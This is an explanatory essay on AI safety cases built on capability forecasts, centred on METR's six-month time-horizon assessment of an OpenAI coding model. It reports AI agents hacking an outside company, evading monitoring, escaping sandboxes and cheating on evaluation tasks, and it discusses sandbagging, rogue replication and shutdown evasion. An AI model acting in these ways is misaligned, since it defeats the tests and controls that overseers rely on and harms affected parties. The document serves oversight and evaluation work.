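# Safety cases that rest on uncertain forecasts: how to assess and revise them

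## What a safety case is, and where forecasts enter it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The nuclear and aviation industries have used safety cases for decades, usually before a major decision such as whether to build or license something. Since about 2024, researchers and companies have been trying to write them for the most capable AI models.

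Some of these cases depend on a forecast. A developer may argue that no model will reach a dangerous level of ability in the next six months, or that protections will be ready before one does. Nobody can test such a claim when the developer makes it, and the decision to train or release a model often cannot wait until somebody can. This makes it hard to build an argument that other people can check, and to know when to abandon it.

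### The parts of a case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and a scope within which the case holds. Engineers often draw a case as a tree, with one claim about the whole system at the top, sub-claims that together imply it underneath, and test results or expert reports at the bottom. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats the argument as the rule that connects evidence to claim. The argument is the part people most easily leave out, but good test results become a safety case only when someone explains why they are enough. That burden lies with the developer, because reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe.

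Buhl and colleagues sketch what a safety case for a current model might contain. A shortened version covering only the danger of cyber-attack could run as follows.

- Setting: anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff.
- Top claim: the probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year.
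- Sub-claim: a model cannot cause such an event by cyber-attack unless it has certain named abilities. Evidence: a consultation of experts, with their names and the method.
- Sub-claim: this model lacks those abilities. Evidence: evaluation results, and a report by outside red-teamers, who try to draw out dangerous behaviour.
- Sub-claim: users will not give it those abilities within a year through better prompts or scaffolding (software that supplies a model with tools and breaks its work into steps). Evidence: an extrapolation of past gains.
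- Assumption: nobody trains the model further beyond a stated amount of computing power.

No test could directly measure a risk of one in ten million. The argument instead relies on the model being unable to carry out the attack, in which case there is no failure rate to measure. It therefore depends heavily on the sub-claim about the coming year. If users find a way to add the missing abilities in that time, the top claim loses its support, however good the original tests were. Such an assumption is called load-bearing, meaning that the whole case fails if the assumption is false.

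Under the sketch, the developer must also prepare a new case once improvements exceed the year's worth that the developer allowed for. A case's validity period is the time or range of conditions for which the developer claims it holds. A trigger is an observation, specified in advance, that obliges the developer to re-examine the case or stop the activity.

### Where the method comes from

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Until then, assurance in industries such as energy and petrochemicals had mostly meant following design rules. Buhl and colleagues trace the wider spread of safety cases to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that a company could follow every rule without assessing whether its system was safe. Buhl and colleagues also concede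 that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Most practitioners think they do, but some safety researchers think they create false confidence.

Safety cases were brought to AI in 2024 by two papers, one by Buhl and colleagues and the other by Clymer and colleagues. That year the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a research programme on safety cases, using a definition from the Ministry of Defence's Standard 00-56. Reliance on forecasts was there from the start. AISI thought full cases for much more advanced models were not yet possible, because anyone writing one would have to make assumptions about experiments nobody had run and methods nobody had invented.

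Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older engineering tradition, think AI researchers borrowed the name and rationale of safety cases but dropped much of the method. They point out that an aerospace engine is safe to deploy because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, with testing as one step among many. In AI, the safety case tends to start when the model is finished and to rest on testers having found nothing wrong. The criticism seems fair as a description, but Lee and colleagues give a reason for the difference. Developers discover an AI model's abilities after training rather than specifying them line by line, so a reviewer can learn less from good design decisions about a language model than about a jet engine.

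### Inability and safeguards

Most AI safety cases so far use one of two arguments. In an inability argument, the developer says that the model could not cause the harm even if it, or its user, tried. In a safeguards argument, the developer grants that the model might be able to, but says that protections will prevent the harm. Buhl and colleagues mention another argument, that a capable model would not use its abilities to do harm. This argument requires some way to establish how the model is disposed to behave.

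The inability argument is attractive because a developer can support it largely by testing, but it stops holding as models improve and reach a capability threshold. This is the level of ability at which a developer judges a model able to cause a specified severe harm unless safeguards are in place. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two such levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model with Critical capability could open new routes and needs safeguards during development as well. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI had preliminary evidence by August 2026 that Astra, an unreleased model, might meet the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company could therefore no longer safely rely on the inability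 argument for that danger.

A safeguards argument can fail in more places. OpenAI's monitoring, as Help Net Security describes it, uses classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A safety case built on this monitoring has to show that the classifiers detect the right things, that the model cannot evade them, and that a pause up to an hour after the system surfaces a concern is still soon enough. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI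 risks, reported in October 2026 that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### Forecast, projection, scenario, upper bound

People use these words loosely, but the differences between them matter in a safety case. An invented example shows the differences using the time horizon, a common measure of AI ability. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of 2 hours fails half the tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours. Its horizon at an 80% success rate would be shorter.

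Suppose the best model today has a time horizon of 2 hours, and horizons have been doubling every six months. If that trend continues for a year, the horizon will be 8 hours. That figure is a projection, which is a future outcome calculated by assuming that a stated trend or assumption holds. Someone can make a projection without believing that the trend will hold. A forecast is a statement about a future quantity or event with a stated or implied probability, for example that next year's horizon is as likely to be above 8 hours as below.

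An upper bound is a value that the forecaster expects the outcome to stay below with a stated probability. Here it might be 20 hours, with 97.5% confidence. A scenario describes one way things could go, without a probability. For example, a new training method arrives tomorrow, the doubling time falls to three months, and the horizon reaches 32 hours within the year. A trend break is a change in the underlying process, like this one, that makes past data a poor guide.

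These statements constrain each other. A forecaster who gives the 32-hour scenario a 5% chance cannot also hold the 20-hour bound, because the bound leaves only a 2.5% chance for everything above it. An upper bound limits the combined probability of all scenarios that would exceed it, including those the forecaster has not considered.

Suppose the safety argument fails at a horizon of 40 hours because the developer has set the capability threshold there. The gap between the forecast of 8 hours and this threshold is the error allowance, or safety margin. It would be just large enough to cover the trend break in the scenario, with about one month to spare before the horizon passed 40 hours.

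If the horizon after a year turns out to be 25 hours, the upper bound has failed. We can judge the forecaster ex post, using knowledge of the outcome and counting the failure against them, or ex ante, considering only what they knew or could reasonably have known when they set the bound. Even well-made 97.5% bounds fail about one time in forty.

Real thresholds are rarely so clear. OpenAI defines its High and Critical levels by harm, so somebody has to argue which measured score corresponds to each. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a later OpenAI proposal that would require companies to show adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set capability limit. The limits would be based mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, along with other evaluations.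 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Someone could forecast a model's perplexity accurately and still misjudge how dangerous the model would be.

### Three ways in for a forecast

The obvious thing to forecast is future capability. For example, METR's November 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rested on a forecast of what models would be able to do over the following six months. Even a case about a single finished model usually needs such a forecast, as the sketch above did, because users keep finding ways to make the model do more.

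The date when safeguards will be ready is less conspicuous and probably just as important. A developer who starts a long training run before its monitoring is complete is assuming that the monitoring will be finished before it is needed. Engineering schedules slip, so a case can fail because the safeguards are late, even if its capability forecast was perfect. A developer can remove the forecast of this date from the argument by holding the run until the safeguards have passed their tests. OpenAI chose to wait in August 2026, after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and held back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Help Net Security reports that this led to significant costs and delays to research.

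The surroundings are the hardest to forecast because the developer controls little of them. Attackers get better tools, rivals release models that change what an attacker can do, and use grows. If a safeguard fails once in ten million attempts, growth from ten million attempts to a billion raises the expected number of failures from one to a hundred. Some of the relevant facts are also hidden. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, when it set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. The root cause had been gone from Brotli's source code since February, but nobody knew at the time that it was a security problem, and no new version came out. A safety case that assumed the surrounding software was sound would have been wrong for months without anyone noticing.

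### A finished model and a training run

Testers can miss a good deal even when they have a finished model to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations before restoring it.

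A safety case for a training run is about a model that does not yet exist, so its main claim is partly a forecast. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward, so the model's abilities and habits can both change during the run. The developer has to argue from earlier models, smaller runs, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

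One response is to rely more on containment, so that safety depends less on what the model turns out to be like. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes relying more on monitoring and sandboxes (closed computing environments without live internet access) during training, when the company is less sure of a model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. These measures can serve as a fallback, a protection meant to work even if the forecast fails. But OpenAI tests the sandboxes by having its strongest models try to escape, and the next run is meant to produce a stronger one. The fallback therefore depends on a forecast that sandboxes that contained current models will also contain the new one. OpenAI recommends repeating the test with checkpoints from the run itself, which reduces this uncertainty but doesn't eliminate it.

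OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make its safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds complexity. The Indian Express notes that the accompanying guidelines, which include rules for review and record-keeping, cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. Feakins and colleagues had already objected to dividing a model's life into separate safety cases like this, arguing that decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next.

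The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the guidelines would put the company far ahead of current practice, but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models that month after one of them got limited internet access through a configuration error. Training resumed on 1 October, three days after the statement. Based on the company's own account of the state of the art, any argument for the restart probably fell short of a full safety case.

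By mid-November OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced, and had agreed to let outside assessors examine some of its safety claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes four claims that Apollo Research, one of the assessors, is due to examine: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Assessors can look for evidence on the first three in records and experiments, but the fourth concerns behaviour that may not have occurred yet, possibly in a model that nobody has trained.

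## A safety argument built on a six-month forecast

In November 2025 METR spent two weeks evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI was about to release. METR mainly wanted to know whether OpenAI's next models might be capable of two things it treats as precursors to an AI takeover. One is automating AI research, which METR defines as AI making researchers more than ten times faster or otherwise causing a rapid burst of progress. The other is rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire the resources they need to run, hold on to them and evade shutdown, all without human help.

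Both could happen inside a company before it releases anything. METR had raised this problem when it evaluated GPT-5 in August. In its GPT-5 system card (a document describing the model's tests and safeguards), OpenAI reports METR's view that if the evaluation had uncovered a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed. Staff can use a model, and thieves can copy it, well before its public release. METR therefore wanted its conclusions to cover some further development as well as the finished model.

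The August assessment allowed for one more improvement as large as the step from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5. That step had raised the time horizon from about 1 hour 30 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes, so the same proportional increase again would have raised it to roughly 3 hours 20 minutes. METR later acknowledged that its reasoning was circular. It had concluded that further progress would be low-risk provided there wasn't much of it, which gave no indication of how long the conclusion would hold. In November METR set the allowance at six months instead, so it had to estimate how far OpenAI's models could improve in that time.

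### The claims the argument needs

The November assessment amounts to an inability argument about models that did not yet exist. It needs five claims.

- GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes (95% interval: 75 to 350 minutes), which fits the past trend.
- On that trend, OpenAI's models will stay below 20 hours for the next six months. METR's own worst-case estimate is 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.
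- AI with a 20-hour horizon could neither speed up AI research tenfold nor carry out rogue replication.
- Without one of those abilities, AI is unlikely to take over.
- The trend does not break.

From these, METR concluded that the risk of takeover from "on-trend agents developed by OpenAI in the next 6 months is very low". It put no number on "very low". The conclusion covers only "on-trend" agents, and METR did not claim to have shown that the trend would hold. Anyone who wants to conclude that OpenAI's models will be safe for six months has to add the claim that it will.

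METR pointed out a gap in the claim that takeover requires one of the two abilities. AI systems might, for example, sabotage work at an AI company and so weaken later attempts to prevent a takeover. METR had assessed this danger for GPT-5 but left most of it out in November, because it was becoming harder to specify which kinds of sabotage to cover and METR thought a convincing answer might require working much more closely with the developer. It also did not assess whether the model was aligned or whether people could misuse it.

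### Measuring the time horizon

The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, ranging from one-second choices to software projects that would take a person up to 30 hours, and timed skilled people on most of them. AI agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. For each agent, the researchers fitted a curve:

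P(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ converts any number into a probability and converts zero into one half, so an agent succeeds half the time on tasks where *t* equals *h*.

METR estimated *h* at 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon at an 80% success rate was only about 30 minutes. METR called the result on trend, but this was a lenient test because the result was compatible with both doubling times METR had found earlier, about seven months over the long run and about four months more recently. Over six months, the slower trend multiplies the horizon by 1.8 and the faster one by 2.8. The measurement could show that the model was not a huge leap, but it could not show which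 trend OpenAI was following.

Other tests supported the same conclusion. METR ran the model and an early checkpoint on two projects that it thought would take a programmer more than 20 hours, a stargazing program and a text adventure game. They failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had. OpenAI found modest gains on its own tests of AI self-improvement, below its threshold for High capability. One of these tests used problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, and the success rate rose from 2% for GPT-5 to 8%. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, a commentary written at the time, called this a really big deal, but the test had only 20 problems, so the difference is about one extra solution.

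### Could the measurement be too low?

An underestimate would weaken everything that follows, so METR looked for ways it might have made one.

One possibility is saturation, where a model fails only broken or unfair tasks, so its score can hardly rise however much it improves. METR reviewed failed runs and identified seven problematic tasks. Removing them raised the new model's horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion, about 28%, so the new model still looked like a small improvement. METR also calculated a score for an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven tasks. That score was inflated by luck, because METR picked the best results after seeing them, but it showed that the test suite could register scores well above 2 hours 42 minutes.

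I'd be less confident about using the same suite to recognise a model with a 20-hour horizon.

According to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), most of the tasks used for the original horizon figures took people eight hours or less, and frontier models could already complete many of them. METR was building longer tasks.

Models also sometimes cheat, getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR's staff confirmed 14 as cheating and reasonably scored them as failures. Counting those 14 as successes would have raised the horizon by more than an hour, to about 3 hours 50 minutes, so the estimate seems to depend heavily on a few results. Counting them as successes and also removing the seven problematic tasks gives 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR thought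 even this "far from concerning".

The test setup is harder to rule out as a source of error. OpenAI had trained the model to use compaction, which lets it keep working after it fills its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). OpenAI credited this ability with much of the model's improvement on cybersecurity tests. METR tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold and a simple scaffold with compaction, and both seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold. But METR could not run the scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, and OpenAI acknowledged that the evaluation may not have made full use of compaction.

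A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily tell when METR was testing it. METR examined the model's written reasoning in 81 transcripts and found no sign of sandbagging, but described this evidence as weak. For GPT-5, according to OpenAI, METR had been able to use a monitor to check 789 runs. METR put more weight on the result matching earlier models, other benchmarks and OpenAI's expectations. To hide a large jump in ability, the model would have had to keep its results consistent with all three.

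### From 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours

METR used a hierarchical bootstrap to estimate a worst case for the next six months. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the existing data and redoing the calculation each time. The hierarchical version, as Kwa and colleagues describe it, first resamples families of related tasks, then tasks within those families, then individual attempts. Resampling by family matters because related tasks tend to be easy or hard together, so treating them as independent would make the results look more certain than they are.

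The extrapolation then had three steps.

1. From each resample, METR calculated both a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a growth rate for OpenAI's models over the past years.
2. It projected the horizon forward at that growth rate, but started the clock 60 days early. OpenAI might have been using an equally capable model internally before the release, in which case its best internal model would already be further along.
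3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of all the projections, meaning the value that 97.5% of them fell below.

Suppose one resample gives a horizon of 4 hours and a doubling time of 120 days. Without the shift, the projection for 120 days after release would be 8 hours. The shift adds another 60 days of growth, or half a doubling, and raises the projection to about 11 hours 20 minutes.

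The horizon and the growth rate are best taken from the same resample, because if the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the growth from one model to the next changes much less. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon.

The result was the worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. The bootstrap shows how the trend might have looked with different tasks and attempts, but it assumes throughout that the trend continues. METR had therefore put an upper bound on a projection, and did not claim a 97.5% chance that OpenAI's models would stay below the worst case. An upper bound on what would actually happen would also have required a probability for a trend break, which METR did not give.

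METR then used 20 hours for the rest of the argument because it believed most ways of extrapolating the trend would give an upper bound below that. It did not describe the other methods, so this step is largely a judgement. The extra margin was useful, since April was only about five months away and the measurement might have been low. Removing the seven problematic tasks would raise the worst case to roughly 17 hours if growth stayed the same. Starting from the 5-hour-15-minute estimate would raise it above 20 hours.

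### Why METR thought 20 hours was too little

METR's case here starts from the view that benchmarks overstate how capable AI agents are in practice. Benchmark tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which real work often lacks. METR noted that agents that could solve many hour-long coding problems had also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

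It also had more systematic evidence. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools were making them faster. When METR gave an AI agent some similar work, the agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a human review. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment.

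This evidence supports treating the benchmark as an upper estimate for the models of early 2025, but the gap might not last. The trial had only 16 developers, and METR was already running a larger one. Kwa and colleagues also found that performance was improving at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. If that pattern holds, models would still reach a given level of ability on messy tasks, but later than on tidy ones.

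METR then considered the two dangers separately. On a tenfold speed-up of research, it argued that people would still need to review, correct and understand the AI's code, and that in some areas this would take more than 10% of the time needed to write it. At exactly 10%, work could go at most ten times faster, even if the AI wrote the code instantly. A larger speed-up would therefore need almost complete automation with very little oversight. METR thought this unlikely for agents that would still fail half of all 20-hour tasks and more than a fifth of day-long tasks.

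METR argued that rogue replication would require an AI system to deal with people trying to stop it, including law enforcement and fraud prevention teams. The system would also need to be reliable at operations much more complex than the benchmark tasks. This seems plausible, but METR offered no test in which agents tried to do these things and failed.

No measurement connects a 20-hour horizon to either danger. OpenAI's summary of the argument cites "previous experience", but nobody had experience of agents with 20-hour horizons, since the best agents had horizons of less than three hours. METR also had very few tasks of that length, and two of its five examples of what such agents would probably fail at were hypothetical. Even for research speed-up, where some data exists, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), called converting time horizons into speed-up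 "nontrivial".

Kwa and colleagues had suggested a different reference point, a horizon of one month of human work (167 hours), and said they could not rule out that a system at that level would be capable of catastrophic harm. Twenty hours is about three doublings below this, which gives METR's judgement some indirect support. But they chose one month partly because new employees start to become useful after about that long, and they did not claim that anything shorter was safe. METR never said what horizon above 20 hours would start to worry it, so readers cannot tell how wrong the projection could be before the conclusion failed.

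### What OpenAI had to vouch for

Some of the argument depends on facts that only OpenAI knew. METR sent the company a list of questions and published a summary of the answers. OpenAI said, among other things, that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities
- it had put no direct pressure on the model in training to hide misaligned reasoning
- the measured abilities fitted the trend it expected from increases in training compute
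- it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results
- it was not relying on the model for critical safety or evaluation work.

METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. A false statement could undermine several parts of the argument at once. For example, if OpenAI had a much better way of running the model, the measured horizon would be too low, and so would every projection from it.

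One answer had changed since August. OpenAI had said then, according to its GPT-5 system card, that there were no elicitation techniques (ways of getting better performance from a model) or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. In November it said that it had shared any such techniques or tools with METR. The later wording leaves open the possibility that some existed, although METR could have taken them into account.

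The support for the 20-hour bound was the least open to outside scrutiny. METR chose the 60-day shift before OpenAI gave it any relevant information. OpenAI later shared information that made METR more confident in both the shift and the 20-hour figure, but that information is confidential, so readers cannot assess it.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published report. The two organisations had an informal understanding that the review was only to check for confidential material, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR also had little time. On 12 November, two days before METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report, OpenAI told it that a bug might have affected the results so far, and METR had to collect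 its main results again.

### If the trend breaks

METR said that an exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend. It said these possibilities made the extrapolation "very uncertain", but in November it assumed that neither would happen. It hoped to work with developers in future to judge how likely they were and to spot them early.

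That left out a large part of the uncertainty. Kwa and colleagues had made a similar forecast over a longer period, estimating when AI would reach a one-month horizon. They said most of their uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and from doubts about whether the benchmark reflected real work, and the bootstrap doesn't measure either of these. The risk from them is smaller over six months than over several years, but the 97.5th percentile doesn't show how large it is.

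The trend may also have already changed. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was significantly above the long-run trend, and that models from 2024 implied a doubling time of 143 days, compared with 207 days over the whole period. They had little confidence in a faster trend for 2024 and 2025 alone, because it was based on only seven frontier models. They also expected that AI would eventually speed up the trend by automating AI research. This is a problem for METR's tenfold threshold, because AI that made researchers only two or three times faster would be well below it but might still shorten the doubling time.

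The forecasting method had little track record. The trend drew on several years of data, but METR had been making projections for only about eight months, long enough to check one six-month forecast from start to finish. METR also warned that the trend might prove less informative than it hoped.

Outside reaction at the time gave little sign that people expected an imminent break. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, as saying that things were going somewhat slower than it had described. But the commentary describes METR's conclusion as not especially comforting, because even if METR was right, six months was not a long time to be confident about.

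## How to build the argument so that the forecast can be checked

METR was unusually open about its reasoning, but its assessment left some gaps. It gave a quantity and a date, but no probability that the trend would hold. It also argued that a 20-hour time horizon was too low to be dangerous, but did not say what time horizon would be dangerous. A developer can avoid these gaps by stating the forecast separately from the argument about what the forecast value means for safety. A reviewer might accept that models will stay below 20 hours and still think that a 15-hour model is dangerous.

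### A general form

Nothing that happens next year could disprove the claim "dangerous capability is some way off", because it names no ability, date or measure. A developer in OpenAI's position in November 2025 might have rewritten it as shown below. The 20-hour figure comes from METR's argument, and the other numbers are invented.

- Claim: until 15 May 2026, none of the developer's models, released or internal, can automate AI research or replicate without human help.
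- Forecast: on that date, the best of these models is as likely to have a 50% time horizon above 6 hours as below, and has a 95% chance of being below 15 hours. Source: an extrapolation from past models, which the forecasters widened to allow for a trend break.
- Failure level: 20 hours. Above this, the developer no longer argues that its models lack the two abilities. Source: a separate report by named experts.
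- Assumption: the tests bring out nearly all of a model's ability. Trigger: someone finds a way of running a model that raises its measured horizon by half.
- Assumption: progress does not speed up sharply. Trigger: any checkpoint passes 8 hours before 1 March.
- Assumption: neither danger appears below 20 hours. Trigger: in a closed test, an agent with a shorter horizon obtains computing power for itself and evades shutdown.
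- Validity period: until 15 May 2026, or until a model reaches 10 hours, whichever comes first.
- Fallback: a monitoring system that can halt every internal agent within an hour, and that skilled human attackers have failed to defeat.

If a trigger fires, the developer stops training more capable models until it has re-examined the case.

The forecast includes a median as well as a 95% bound because the bound alone is hard to check. The bound should hold nineteen times in twenty, so one success is little evidence of the forecaster's accuracy. The outcome should exceed the 6-hour median about half the time, so consistently low forecasts will become apparent sooner.

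The fallback deserves the most suspicion because, like OpenAI's sandboxes, it may fail against models stronger than those used to test it. The example therefore uses human attackers, although they may not attack as a more capable model would.

A reviewer can ask where each number came from, which isn't useful with a vague phrase like "some way off". But this doesn't make the forecast accurate, because a developer can still fill in every line with numbers that have little support.

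### Stating the assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) tried to list what must be true before anyone can infer safety from AI evaluations. They start from the way developers usually try to anticipate dangerous models. Evaluators think of ways a future model could do harm, choose precursor abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, and design tasks to test for them. If a model passes these tests, the developer stops until it has sufficient precautions in place.

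They find seven assumptions in this procedure:

1. The evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways to do harm.
2. The test tasks are a good measure of the precursor abilities.
3. A model cannot gain the dangerous ability without first gaining the precursors.
4. The evaluators get the model to show its full ability.
5. The gap between precursor and danger, measured in computing power, is large enough for evaluators to notice the first before the second arrives.
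6. Someone is tracking everything that makes models more capable, including data and algorithms as well as computing power.
7. Forecasts based on all this are accurate enough.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers could plausibly justify the assumption about tracking inputs if they report honestly. They are much less hopeful about the other assumptions. Nobody has a method for predicting how large the gap between a precursor ability and a dangerous one will be, or whether there will be a gap, since both abilities might come from the same underlying improvement. They also distinguish misuse from harm that a model causes on its own. Experts may be able to anticipate what a human attacker would try, but a model might find a route that no human considered and that doesn't require the skills being tested.

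The paper proposes that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and justifications, except where publication would help attackers, and have outside experts review them. If the justifications are missing or inadequate, development should stop. For high-risk systems, reviewers should be satisfied that the assumptions hold with very high probability.

Taken literally, this would probably have stopped frontier development in 2024, because the paper says that several of the assumptions could not be justified at the time. A regulator who did not want that result would have to accept an unjustified assumption, and would then be under pressure to accept more. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects this to happen. He argues that nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so reviewers will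 have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies press to continue. He thinks companies will probably carry on dangerously with a stamp of approval.

This objection is a strong reason not to treat a list of assumptions as permission to proceed, but a weaker reason not to write one, because a developer still relies on the assumptions it leaves unstated.

### Signposts and hedges

A developer can still do something about an assumption that it cannot justify. Military planners have long had this problem, and *Assumption-based planning* (Dewar, 1993), a report that the US Army sponsored at the American research institute RAND, offered them a method for planning in "very uncertain times". RAND's 2002 book of the same name traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had not expected to fail or had "forgotten" they were making.

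Dewar's method takes an existing plan through five steps. Planners first identify the plan's assumptions. They then consider which plausible events could break them, and select the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. For each of these, they choose signposts that warn when the assumption is becoming less safe, shaping actions that make it more likely to hold, and hedging actions that prepare for its failure. Mind Tools, a management-training site, gives the example of a restaurant meal, where a diner can do little about the weather but can make a free table more likely by phoning well in advance.

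Suppose a developer plans to start a training run in April and assumes that its new monitoring system will be ready. The assumption is load-bearing because the safety case depends on the monitoring, and vulnerable because software is often late. As a signpost, the developer could test in February whether the system catches a set of planted attacks. It could shape the outcome by moving engineers onto the monitoring project. As a hedge, it could have other work ready for the computing cluster in April, so that postponing the run would cost less.

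Arranging other work in advance makes it easier for a developer to act on a bad result from the February trial. Without that hedge, a developer with an idle cluster and an impatient customer has a strong reason to decide that the trial went well enough.

A signpost also has to appear early enough for planners to respond. Dewar links signposts to warning times, and in this example a trial in the last week of March would be nearly useless. Planners use their judgement about how to respond to a signpost, whereas a trigger commits the developer in advance to re-examining the case or stopping. A safety case probably needs both, with signposts early on, when the evidence is weak, and triggers later.

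Assumption-based planning does not require planners to say how likely an assumption is to fail. That may be a strength when an army is deciding what to prepare for, but it makes the method insufficient for a safety case, because reviewers need to know whether the remaining risk is one in ten or one in a million.

### Counter-arguments on the record

Forgotten assumptions are the hardest to list. One way to find them is to raise objections to the argument and record each one. Safety engineers call a recorded objection a defeater, a term from philosophy for a reason that would weaken or overturn a conclusion. Authors attach each defeater to the part of the case it challenges, and must then answer it, change the case, or mark it as unresolved.

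Suppose the claim is that a developer's best model has a horizon below 20 hours. An internal test result of 25 hours would be a rebutting defeater, because it is direct evidence that the claim is false. A broken task in the test suite would be an undermining defeater, because it makes the evidence less reliable without showing that the claim is false. A new training method would be an undercutting defeater, because it weakens the inference from the evidence to the claim. Past horizons may be accurate and still be a poor guide to the horizon of a model trained in a new way.

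METR did something close to this without using the word. It answered the doubt about broken tasks by recalculating without them, only partly answered the doubt about sandbagging, and left open the possibility of a trend break. A hurried reader would have learned more from a list marking each objection as answered, partly answered or open than from the phrase "very low".

Forecasts are especially vulnerable to undercutting defeaters, and further testing often does little to resolve them. METR could have run ten times as many tasks and got a much narrower interval for the model's current horizon, but this would not have made a new training method any less likely. A reviewer should be suspicious if an author answers an undercutting defeater mostly with more data of the same kind.

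The method's obvious weakness is that authors tend to think of objections they can answer. A case with forty closed defeaters looks impressive even if nobody has written down the most important one. It helps if people with a reason to find fault can add defeaters, and if somebody other than the author decides when an answer is good enough.

### Cases that change with the evidence

Triggers and defeaters are of little use if nobody looks at the safety case after approval. Feakins and colleagues say that engineers have always meant to keep and revise safety cases from the start of development until the system is retired. They cite a 2008 criticism of "shelf-ware", safety cases that sit unread after approval, and warn against "paper safety", in which writing the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They also object to Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that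 AI safety arguments could become hard standards, because fixed rules would lose the flexibility that justifies having a safety case.

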